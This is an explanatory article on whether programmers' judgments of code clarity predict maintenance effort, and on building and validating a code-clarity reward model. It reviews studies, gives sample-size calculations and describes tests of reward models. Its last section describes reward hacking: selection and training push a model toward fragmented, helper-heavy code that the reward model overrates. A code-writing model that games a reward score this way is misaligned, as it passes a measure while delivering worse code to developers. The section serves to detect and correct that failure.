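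|---|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 | 26 of 28 |
| The same, correct predictions only | 0.79 | 25 of 28 |
| Time to write a summary | 0.71 | 24 of 28 |
| Rating of the task's difficulty | 0.64 | 23 of 28 |
| Rating of the method's difficulty | 0.50 | 21 of 28 |
| Reading time before the questions | 0.50 | 21 of 28 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 | 11 of 28 |

The experts evidently noticed much of what slowed the students down in working out what the code did. The students' own ratings matched the panel less well. Chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.50, in either direction, about one time in nine, and one of at least 0.64 about one time in 32. The correlation for the rating of the method, the measure closest to what a collector would ask for, is therefore not statistically significant. But this rating differs from the best measure by only five pairs,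 so another eight methods could easily change the order of the table.

The experts made their ranking by reading, and the students did not change any code. The study therefore compares several ways of measuring comprehension but does not test modification. The researchers excluded debugging and maintenance tasks because of their cost, and they say their measures may miss maintainability. They also chose methods that need no knowledge of the surrounding project, which a real change often requires.

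### How seldom studies ask people to change code

Arvan and colleagues also updated a survey of the tasks used in experiments on code comprehension up to March 2026.

| Task | Studies |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 37 |
| Predict the output | 30 |
| Summarize the code | 25 |
| Rate how comprehensible the code is | 13 |
| Extend the code | 4 |
| Fix a bug | 4 |
| Refactor the code | 3 |

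The review *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* found that 15 of 54 studies had people act on the code in some way. At most 11 asked people to extend, fix or refactor code, and the number could be lower because one study can use several tasks. Thirty asked for opinions, and nine of those measured nothing else. Few experiments can therefore show whether readers' opinions predict how hard code is to change.

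### Easier to change but harder to understand

One of those few experiments suggests that programmers' judgments of how readable code is can conflict with how hard it is to change. In *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding*, Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge (2023) gave each of 40 advanced students one of two Java programs with the same function. Both programs listed parts of a software project alphabetically by full name, which begins with the package name. The students had to make the program sort by short name instead.

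In the more modular program, a one-line method near the top of a file determined the order. In the other, the equivalent code was ten lines in the middle of a 65-line method. More students succeeded with the modular program, but they tended to rate it as less understandable than the other group rated theirs.

A possible reason is that the modular program had more classes, more dependencies between them and more levels of inheritance. A student who only wants to change the sorting can ignore most of that, but it affects how understandable the program seems. The researchers had also noticed in their teaching that students who wrote less modular programs often described them as easier to understand.

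This result suggests that readers may choose wrongly, but it doesn't prove it. The difference in ratings was only a trend, and nobody compared the two programs side by side. The researchers picked the programs with this change in mind. A change that affected many classes at once might have been easier in the program with fewer classes.

Shape of Code's *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (2019) revisits four older experiments by Korson and Vaishnavi, in which seven people from industry and nine students modified modular and monolithic versions of programs of about 900 lines. According to the post, the largest differences in such experiments are usually between people, followed by the effect of practice and then the technique under study. It presents these experiments as an exception, with a large difference between the two versions. Program structure can therefore greatly affect how long a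 change takes, although 16 people are too few to say by how much. The experiments also don't show whether readers would have picked the version that was faster to change.

### Seventy-five developers extending other people's code

The largest of these experiments, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), used mostly professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. A second group then each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI, mainly by adding cost to the recipe search. Seventy-five developers in the second group submitted a working result.

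Those who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. Average ratings of how productive they had felt, on a five-point scale, were 3.95 and 4.06. Those with AI-assisted code were thus somewhat faster but felt slightly less productive, though both differences could easily be chance. The first group worked in late 2024, mostly with assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, so the comparison is weak evidence about code from today's agents.

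Borg and colleagues did not have readers judge the solutions. The AI-assisted solutions added comments more often than the others (79% versus 54%), so readers who like comments might have preferred the AI-assisted code. With readers' judgments, the experiment could have tested whether that preference predicted the time needed to change the code.

The experiment also shows that the difficulty of a change is hard to measure. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. Across both phases, 73 of the 151 participants did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' estimates, to the nearest half hour. One developer needed two to four hours to pass the tests and then spent another eight to twelve refactoring, expecting the code to be reviewed as it would be in a paid job. The analysis counted 13 hours,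 most of which had little to do with how hard the change was.

The code that developers received also influenced how they changed it. Those given AI-assisted code introduced an overly complex condition in 18% of cases, compared with 3% for the others. They typically did so by adding a third check to an existing line. This may be the quickest way to finish, but it leaves a longer condition for the next programmer, and the time for a single change does not include any extra work this causes later.

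### Feeling that one understands

Readers can wrongly believe they understand code even when they don't have to change it. Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, measured perceived and actual understanding separately. They showed 63 developers up to eight snippets each and collected 444 evaluations. Developers first said whether they understood a snippet, and those who said yes then answered three questions about it.

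The researchers illustrate the difference with four lines of Java that fetch the cookies for a web address, log them and attach them to a request. The code is short and the names are informative, so most readers would call it clear. But someone who doesn't know the library can't tell whether fetching the cookies might fail or return nothing, which a programmer needs to know to add error handling.

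Scalabrino and colleagues also tested 121 automatic measures, including code length, complexity and readability scores. None correlated significantly with perceived or actual understanding, so a collector can't replace people's judgments with one of these measures. Feitelson cautions that a developer could correctly answer the study's questions, about such things as the meaning of a name or the purpose of a call, without fully understanding the code.

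Informative names can mislead. Feitelson recounts an experiment in which people saw six functions from utility libraries, either with their original names or with the variables renamed `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. For three of the functions, the original names did not make people significantly faster, and all the mistakes occurred in the versions with those names. Judges comparing the two versions would almost certainly have called the original names clearer.

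People's impressions of code can also change when their performance doesn't. This happened when Wyrich and colleagues showed students made-up difficulty scores, and in Börstler and Paech's study of code comments.

Measured difficulty can also mislead. The time a task takes depends on practice. Arvan and colleagues' students spent about 16 seconds less on each successive method and were no less accurate, so the same method would look easier near the end of a session than at the start. Feitelson also points out that a programmer can fix some bugs or move lines into a new function without understanding what the code does, in which case a quick, correct change shows only that this particular change was easy.

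If the aim is to reduce the cost of maintenance, time and errors should count for more than how difficult the change feels. Felt difficulty is still worth recording, because programmers may put off working on code they find unpleasant. It also helps explain why reading judgments may not match measured performance. If the code readers prefer feels easier to change but takes just as long, they correctly predicted how the work would feel but not how long it would take.

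### The case for relying on readers

A maintainer has to understand code before changing it safely. Arvan and colleagues cite estimates that understanding code takes 58% to 70% of a programmer's time. If understanding takes 60% of the time for a change, and a clearer version reduces that part by 30%, the whole change takes 18% less time, provided the editing takes no longer.

A study by Chen and colleagues, described by Scalabrino and colleagues, gives some direct evidence for this reasoning. Six graduate students carried out 44 maintenance tasks, and code that people rated as better structured, better organized and more self-explanatory took less effort. This comes close to what a collector wants to know, but six people are very few. The ratings would also need to be made before the work to show that readers can predict the effort, because people who have just struggled with some code are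 likely to rate it lower.

Broader but indirect evidence comes from *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020), which combined data from ten studies with 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. It examined cognitive complexity, an automatic measure that adds points for loops, conditions and other breaks in the flow of a program, with extra points for nesting. Code with more points took longer to understand, and people rated it as harder. The results for correctness were mixed.

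Borg and colleagues cite a similar link for CodeHealth, a score that falls as a tool finds more structural problems in the code. In earlier work, CodeHealth matched professionals' judgments in Schnappinger and colleagues' dataset better than competing measures, and low scores were associated with higher maintenance costs and more defects. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, the company that produces the score.

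Both findings connect judgments to performance through a third measure, which is a weaker link than it seems. If a measure correlates at 0.5 with people's ratings and at 0.5 with the time they need, the correlation between ratings and time could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The measure may reflect one aspect of the code that affects ratings and another that affects time.

### The case against

The estimated 18% saving depends on the clearer version being no harder to edit. If editing accounts for the other 40% of the time and takes 45% longer, the saving disappears. Adding the log entry to the compact invoice function could be such a case.

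Many changes also depend on code that the judges never see. When they compare two isolated functions, they can't tell how easy either would be to find in a project, or what else would break if someone changed it.

Readers' judgments are probably most reliable when two versions of the code differ only in how quickly someone can work out what it does. One example is replacing `x[3]` with `is_unpaid`, since almost any change to the function's logic requires knowing what the field means. Judgments about structure are less trustworthy because the best structure depends on the change being made. A collector can provisionally accept the first kind of judgment but should test judgments about structure before calling the resulting score a measure of maintainability.

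### A validation protocol

The test needs one group of programmers to read the pairs and another to change the code. It can use pairs the collector already has:

1. Draw 40 pairs at random from the collection. Put each function into a small working project, so that participants have to find the place to edit.
2. Ask an engineer who knows this kind of software, but has not seen the two versions, to list the changes it is likely to need. Pick one at random for each pair.
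3. Write tests for the changed behavior that work with both versions. Show participants some of the tests and hide the rest.
4. Ask ten readers per pair which version makes it easier to work out what the function does and why. Ask ten others which version they would rather start from to make the chosen change.
5. Give the same change request to programmers who have not judged that pair. Assign each of them one of the two versions at random.
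6. Record the time until the visible tests pass and ask how difficult the change felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only then run the hidden tests, so that the result can't influence the rating.

The list of likely changes comes from *Methodology for Assessing the State of the Practice for Domain X* (2021), which proposes a similar experiment for whole software packages. The paper limits the experiment to likely changes because nobody can design software to make every change equally easy. Choosing the change without seeing the code also prevents the collector from picking one that suits a favorite version. Each programmer should change only one version of a pair, because the second attempt would be faster regardless of the version.

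Borg and colleagues' difficulties suggest further rules. Participants should receive a working setup, reserve an uninterrupted hour and stop once the visible tests pass. They should know that nobody will grade the elegance of their work. Researchers also need to decide whether to allow AI tools. Banning them makes the task less like ordinary work in 2026, but if participants hand the change to an agent, the completion time is a poor measure of how hard the code is for a person to change.

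Some participants will not finish, and leaving them out would bias the result. Suppose 12 of 50 people run out of time on one version, but only 2 of 50 do on the other. Comparing only those who finished would make the first version look easier than it is, because its slowest participants would be missing. Feitelson suggests treating the time for an incorrect answer as censored, meaning that the true time is known only to be longer than the one recorded. The same approach works for people who run out of time and for changes that fail the hidden tests.

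### How many programmers one pair needs

Programmers differ so much in speed that comparing two versions of a single function takes a surprisingly large number of them. Because a few people take very long, it is best to analyze the logarithm of the time. If that logarithm has standard deviation $\sigma$, and one version takes $\rho$ times as long as the other, the number of people needed for each version is

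$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\log \rho)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $\sigma = 0.6$, about two thirds of programmers would need between 11 and 36 minutes for a change that typically takes 20. If one version takes 20% longer, the difference in log time is $\log 1.2 = 0.182$, and the formula gives 170 people per version, or 340 in total. The uncertainty in Borg and colleagues' medians implies a standard deviation closer to 0.7, which would require even more people.

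| Extra time for the slower version | People per version, $\sigma = 0.6$ | People per version, $\sigma = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 | 850 |
| 20% | 170 | 230 |
| 50% | 35 | 47 |
| 100% | 12 | 16 |

The same calculation shows why Borg and colleagues' experiment could not settle the matter. With 72 usable completion times, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one kind of code took about 60% longer to extend than the other. The median times differed by 27%.

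Detecting a difference in errors takes even more people, about 200 per version if 20% of changes to one version fail the hidden tests and 10% of changes to the other do. Detecting a difference in felt difficulty takes the fewest. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 63 people per version are enough to detect a half-point difference. Researchers may therefore be drawn to measuring only felt difficulty, although it is the outcome most likely to share the errors in the readers' judgments.

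### What pooling over many pairs saves

Collectors mainly need to know whether the versions that readers prefer are faster to change on average, and rarely how long one particular function takes. They can therefore combine results from programmers working on different pairs. If each programmer makes several changes, half to preferred versions and half to rejected ones, differences in programmers' overall speed largely cancel out. Differences in difficulty between pairs also largely cancel out, as long as both versions of each pair get equally many attempts.

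Suppose stable differences between people account for half of the variance of 0.36 in the single-pair example. This seems reasonable, given Shape of Code's remark that people usually differ more than techniques do. The remaining variance is $\sigma_e^2 = 0.18$. The benefit of the preferred version will also vary from pair to pair, with a standard deviation $\tau$ on the log scale. With $N$ completed changes spread over $K$ pairs, the variance of the estimated average difference is roughly

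$$\frac{4\sigma_e^2}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{K}.$$

An experiment with 40 pairs and 60 programmers who make four changes each would produce 240 completed changes, three for each version of each pair. With $\tau = 0.2$, the variance is $0.72/240 + 0.04/40 = 0.004$, so the standard error is 0.063. If the rejected versions take 20% longer on average, the experiment has about an 82% chance of detecting the difference. Testing each of the 40 pairs separately would take 13,600 completed changes.

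At 20 minutes per change and $80 an hour, the 240 changes cost $6,400. The 800 reading judgments add about $2,100 if each takes two minutes. Testing a single pair with 340 programmers would cost about $9,100. Changes as large as those in Borg and colleagues' experiment would take more than two hours each and make the pooled version several times as expensive, so it is best to begin with small changes.

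Pooling estimates only the average benefit. If that average is 20% and $\tau$ is 0.2, readers would prefer the slower version in almost one pair in five. Three attempts per version are far too few to identify those pairs.

Forty pairs are also barely enough to show whether larger majorities among readers correspond to larger time savings. Noise would account for three times as much of the variance in the pairs' estimates as real differences would, which would halve any measured correlation. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.3, and 40 pairs give slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. With 100 pairs and 600 changes, the chance rises to about 86%. To answer this question, the collector should therefore add pairs rather than more attempts on the same ones.

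A result close to zero would also be informative. With a standard error of 0.063, an estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about 12% less time to 13% more. That would rule out an average saving of 20%, at least for changes of this kind.

The collector should analyze the two questions that readers answered separately. If only the answers about a specific change predict how long changes take, the main collection should ask that question. If the answers to both questions predict how difficult a change feels but not time or errors, the reward model will learn what programmers find pleasant to work on. A company may want that, but should not expect it to lower maintenance costs. The best time for this test is right after the pilot, before the collector has paid for thousands of answers to the wrong question.

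## Training the reward model and testing what it learned

Under the budget worked out earlier, the collector might have 24,000 training pairs with one judgment each and 600 test pairs with ten each. Training a reward model on the training pairs is quick compared with collecting them. It takes more work to find out whether the model's score measures clarity or something that was only correlated with clarity in the data.

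### Splitting by problem and by judge

If the collector splits the judgments at random between the training and test sets, versions of the same function will end up in both. Suppose the terse invoice function loses to the compact one in the training set and to the spelled-out one in the test set. A reward model can get the test pair right just by memorizing that the terse version lost. All pairs written for one programming problem should therefore go in the same set.

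Near-copies cause the same problem. For their Themis reward models, Paul and colleagues trained on commits made before March 2019 and tested on commits made to different projects between June 2019 and January 2021. They also removed every training example whose request shared 13 consecutive words with a test request.

Splitting the data by judge shows whether the score suits programmers whose choices the model has never seen. If the collector sets aside a fifth of the problems and a fifth of the judges, about 64% of the judgments are left for training and only 4% combine a new problem with a new judge. The other 32% combine a new problem with a familiar judge, or the reverse. These can't be used for training, but they help explain errors. For example, if accuracy on new problems is 76% for familiar judges and 70% for new ones, the model has partly learned particular judges' tastes. A collector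 who pays for test pairs separately can avoid wasting judgments by recruiting different judges for those pairs.

### One score or a score for each criterion

Judges may have answered two questions, one about understanding the code and one about changing it. The collector can train a separate model for each, or train one model that reads the criterion along with the request and the code. Paul and colleagues chose a single model. About 65% of their training examples stated exactly one of five criteria, 20% listed all five and 15% stated none. They then varied this recipe for their model with 8 billion parameters:

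| Version of the model | Accuracy on readability and maintainability pairs | Accuracy on correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion stated | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| All five criteria listed when scoring | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| No criterion in training or scoring | 82.1% | 90.6% |
| Trained on readability and maintainability pairs only | 71.1% | 76.6% |
| Five single-criterion models merged into one | 62.4% | 83.6% |

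Stating the criterion added about four points on readability. The model trained only on readability pairs did worse on readability than the model trained on everything, but it also had far less data. Despite its training, it was better at picking correct code than readable code. The correctness pairs may be easier, but Paul and colleagues also note that commits meant to improve other qualities often change what the code does, so their "readability" labels probably carry some information about correctness.

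They blame the poor result of merging on the five models' different score ranges. A developer who adds two separately trained clarity scores faces the same problem, because a score that varies three times as widely as the other counts three times as much in the total.

Liu and colleagues also put the criterion in the input of CodeFavor, their family of preference models. Leaving it blank lowered average accuracy from 75.7% to 70.6% for one model and from 73.5% to 63.2% for a smaller one. Using a general criterion instead lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

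Using criteria can also make a judge less accurate. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) used a model judge, without training it, to predict users' votes from *BigCodeArena*. When asked directly which answer users preferred, the judge matched their votes 60.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55.0% when it scored each answer separately on a list of criteria, and was 61.8% when it compared the two answers on each criterion. The full method reached 66.3%. It discarded verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, and gave the judge written guidance about where its choices had differed from users' choices on other examples. Adding only that guidance to the direct judge raised its accuracy to 64.4%, so information about people's choices helped more than the criteria did. Many of these votes concern websites and games that users tried out, so the results are weak evidence about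 judging clarity.

### CodeFavor's pairs from commits and critiques

Liu and colleagues trained CodeFavor on pairs that no programmer had judged. They made them in two ways.

Of the pairs, 20,641 came from a set of 22,469 Python commits. Llama 3 70B, a language model, explained each change and discarded those that were trivial or ambiguous. It rewrote the old and new code to bring out the difference, then added a request that both versions answer and a criterion on which the new one was better. For the other 41,595 pairs, the much smaller Llama 3 8B wrote solutions to 50,661 programming tasks, and the 70B model reviewed them and revised 82%. Each revision counted as the better version.

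The labels depend heavily on the reviewer. When the 8B model reviewed its own solutions, it accepted 27% of them without revision, compared with 18% for the larger reviewer. A preference model trained on the 8B model's pairs averaged 68.2% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the larger reviewer's pairs.

CodeFavor takes two pieces of code together and outputs either a choice of "A" or "B" or a written comparison. It doesn't score functions individually, so it isn't a reward model in the sense used so far. Ranking eight answers by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders, while a reward model needs only eight scores.

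Training helped some models and not others on the 145 pairs that developers had judged:

| Starting model | Before training | Trained to answer "A" or "B" | Trained to write a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 66.2% | 64.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.1% | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |

The two weakest models gained up to ten points, while the other two hardly changed. Mistral Large 2, a general model without CodeFavor training, scored highest, at 71.7%. With only 145 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

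Even 71.7% is probably well below the highest accuracy a model could reach. Liu and colleagues kept 145 of 309 pairs, those on which three developers did not conflict. If the developers split on all the others, the highest possible accuracy on the 145 depends on how disputed each pair was. At one extreme, 90 pairs were clear to everyone and the developers chose at random on the other 219, agreeing by chance on about 55. The best possible model would then be right on 81% of the 145. At the other extreme, every pair was equally disputed, and the best model would be right on about 97%. These limits would be higher if some of the dropped pairs were ties. The gap need not reflect a failure to recognize good code, because the developers chose the version they would use, while CodeFavor's training pairs concerned whatever criterion the reviewing model had picked.

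### Themis and its commit labels

Themis gives each piece of code a score and comes in six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The largest source of its 350,000 training pairs is GitHub commits, which supplied 126,586. Other sources include solutions into which a language model inserted bugs, and contest programs that differ in speed or memory use.

To find the readability pairs, Paul and colleagues searched for commits using terms such as "clean up", "refactor" and "dead code", and trained a classifier on the results to find more. They kept single-file changes that were part of a merged pull request and were not later reverted. They also required several language models to classify each change as having a single clear purpose, then used a language model to write a request to go with the code.

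The 32B Themis model picked the later version in 87.6% of the test pairs for readability and maintainability. The best existing reward model in the comparison, Athene-RM-70B, scored 75.5%, and the smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 78.8%. But 1,371 of these 1,499 test pairs came from the same kind of commit search as the training pairs. For the other 128, a code analyzer had confirmed the fix. The smallest Themis model probably beat one more than a hundred times its size because it had learned what a cleanup commit looks like. Programmers may well agree with most of these labels, since other developers accepted the changes. Checking this would be fairly cheap, since three judgments on each of 500 test pairs would cost about $4,000 at two minutes per judgment and $80 an hour.

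Commit pairs are still useful to someone with a modest number of human judgments. Paul and colleagues first trained Themis on 110,000 mostly general preference pairs, then on code. In a simplified version of the 8B model, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on readability from 82.6% to 80.6%. A collector could similarly train on commit pairs first and then on programmers' judgments, which can correct some of the errors the model learned from the commits.

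### Labels from linters and token counts

Some datasets described as human preferences contain no human choices between two versions. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, built preference pairs from solutions that had passed all the tests for a programming problem. Software chose the better one:

| Stated preference | What decided the label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
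| No "code smells" (signs of deeper problems) | Pylint, a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code | 9,077 |
| Low complexity | Number of independent paths through the code | 3,392 |
| Conciseness | Number of tokens, with the shortest solution preferred | 3,349 |

The terse invoice function would rank above the spelled-out one on token count. The two would tie on path count, because both contain one loop and two conditions. Neither measure accounts for the difference in clarity between `x[3]` and `is_unpaid`.

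Yin and colleagues used the pairs to train code-writing models without a reward model, and evaluated them with the same tools. After one model was trained on the preferred solutions, the share of its correct solutions with no Pylint warnings rose from 82.1% to 94.8%. This increase doesn't establish that programmers would find the code clearer.

A reward model trained on a tool's labels learns to imitate the tool, which the developer could run instead. One trained on a language model's labels learns to imitate that model's judgments, but takes less compute to run. The collector can check how closely the tool or language model matches programmers' judgments by running it on pairs that people have already judged. If a linter matches the majority's choice on 58% of those pairs, a reward model that imitates the linter perfectly will also match it on 58%.

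### Predicting developers' real choices

Mittal and colleagues used their evaluation method, TRACE, to test how well existing models (11 model judges and two reward models) predict what developers choose while working. They used about 500 choices each from code completion, code editing and chat. They gave every model judge each pair in both orders, and the accuracy figures below for model judges leave out pairs where the answer changed with the order.

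| Setting | Best model judge | Best reward model | Majority of other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Editing | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 53.4% | 70.0% |

The best model judges were thus only 6 to 18 points better than guessing, and these figures overstate how well they did. The best judge for chat, Atla Selene 1, gave a valid answer that stayed the same after the swap on only 36% of pairs. The comparison with people is also uncertain because it uses only 30 pairs per setting. For editing, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the best model may already be close to the ceiling.

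Both reward models did slightly worse than chance on edits and only slightly better on chat. They have 0.4 billion and 2 billion parameters, were not built for code, and could not process the longest inputs in full. Their results are weak evidence about larger models such as Themis.

Besides giving too little weight to clarity in completions and edits, the models tended to give too much weight to whether a completion's logic worked. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued detail specific to the user's problem. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on factors such as team conventions, which aren't visible in a block of code. If so, a collector who uses a model to label pairs will get labels that are least reliable on clarity, the quality the collection is meant to measure.

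High scores on public benchmarks are no guarantee either. Skywork Critic, the best judge of edits at 56.1%, scores 93.3% on RewardBench.

Few public reports appear to describe training a code-writing model on programmers' clarity judgments. Liu, Paul, Yin and their colleagues all relied mainly on other labels. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a readability model that uses pretrained language models to measure features of code. It reports that this model agrees with people better than earlier readability models do, and it proposes using such scores in training. With so little precedent, anyone collecting these judgments has to test how far a clarity score can be trusted.

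### Accuracy against the ceiling

The easiest test is to count how often the reward model predicts a judge's choice on the 600 test pairs. Interpreting the result requires knowing the accuracy ceiling and the accuracy of a model given only length and comments. If the ceiling is 79% and the simple model reaches 60%, a reward model at 75% has learned most of what can be learned about ordinary pairs, while one at 62% has learned little beyond length and comments.

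### Matched pairs

Next, the collector scores both versions of each matched pair with the reward model and compares the difference with the judges' choices. In the earlier example, the judges' preference for a comment that repeats the code corresponded to a score difference of 0.41. A reward model that adds 1.2 for such a comment overstates their preference, and training on its scores would fill the code with comments. A model corrected for the presence of comments should add about 0.

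The collector should also check that real improvements still raise the score. For example, replacing `x[3]` with `is_unpaid` should raise it clearly, even though the new name is longer.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if judges choose a version 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%. To check this, the collector groups the test pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the judges' votes.

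Ranking accuracy can't reveal a calibration error. The earlier model trained only on unanimous votes predicted that 95% of programmers would prefer the more popular version, when 73% did. Dividing all its scores by three lowers the prediction to 73% without changing the order of any pair. It also restores the intended balance between clarity and the other rewards. But one division can't fix a model that is overconfident about comments and underconfident about names, so the collector should check calibration separately for different kinds of pairs.

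Good calibration on ordinary code doesn't carry over to unusual code. Paul and colleagues penalized large scores because reward models tend to be poorly calibrated outside their normal range. When they made the penalty much stronger, accuracy fell.

### New judgments of high-scoring code

Using a reward model for training or selection favors code that it scores unusually high, and a random test set contains little such code. Results for correctness, which can be checked by running tests instead of asking judges, show how much this matters. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems and checked whether the top ten included a correct one. They also tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect code altered in ways known to fool judges.

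| Reward model | Accuracy on ordinary correctness pairs | Correct solution in the top ten | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 25–29% | 52–54% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 87.3% | 90–91% | 57–58% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 95–96% | 72–75% |
| Themis 32B | 94.3% | 97–99% | 81–83% |

Athene, Skywork and CodeScaler are nearly tied on ordinary pairs but far apart on the other two tests. Part of the difference arises because CodeScaler specializes in contest problems, but nobody could have predicted it from the accuracy on ordinary pairs.

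The same can happen with clarity. Suppose one answer in 100 splits a simple function into a dozen one-line helpers, so that the invoice function calls `is_after_cutoff`, `line_amount` and ten others. Each helper is easy to read, and the reward model gives these answers its highest scores. But judges have to jump from helper to helper, and they choose such an answer over an ordinary one only 20% of the time.

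Only about 12 of 600 random test pairs contain a fragmented answer. If the model is right on 76% of the other pairs and 20% of these, its overall accuracy is 74.9%, still close to the ceiling of 79%. The matched pairs can't be used to detect the problem, because nobody thought to build one with helpers. Checking calibration might help. If the 12 pairs are among 100 for which the model predicts 95% agreement, judges will agree with it on only 86% of that group.

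The developer then generates several answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score. New judges compare that answer with an ordinary answer to the same request. The third column is based on the assumption that selection works as intended whenever no fragmented answer is available.

| Answers generated per request | Selected answer is fragmented | Judges prefer the selected answer, if none are fragmented | Judges prefer the selected answer, overall |
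|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 65% | 63% |
| 16 | 15% | 72% | 64% |
| 64 | 47% | 76% | 49% |
| 256 | 92% | 78% | 24% |

The reward model's score rises with each row of the table. With 16 answers to choose from, the selected code is still clearly better than ordinary code. With 64 it is no better, and with 256 it is worse. Training can favor high scores at least as strongly as this selection does, since each update makes high-scoring answers more common.

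A fresh round of judgments therefore has to include code chosen under strong selection. The collector should use new requests and new judges but ask the original question, then compare the judges' choices with the reward model's predictions at each level of selection. If the model predicts that judges will choose the selected code 95% of the time and they choose it 24% of the time, someone should read the worst pairs and ask the judges for written reasons, where they would soon mention the helpers.

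The collector can then add these pairs to the training data, retrain the reward model and repeat the round with other requests and judges. Until the result holds up, the developer can limit the damage by generating fewer answers, stopping training early or raising the penalty for drifting from the original model. The final round should compare code from the model before and after training, because training may expose errors that selection did not. A round of 300 judgments has a standard error of about three percentage points and costs $800, at two minutes per judgment and $80 an hour.
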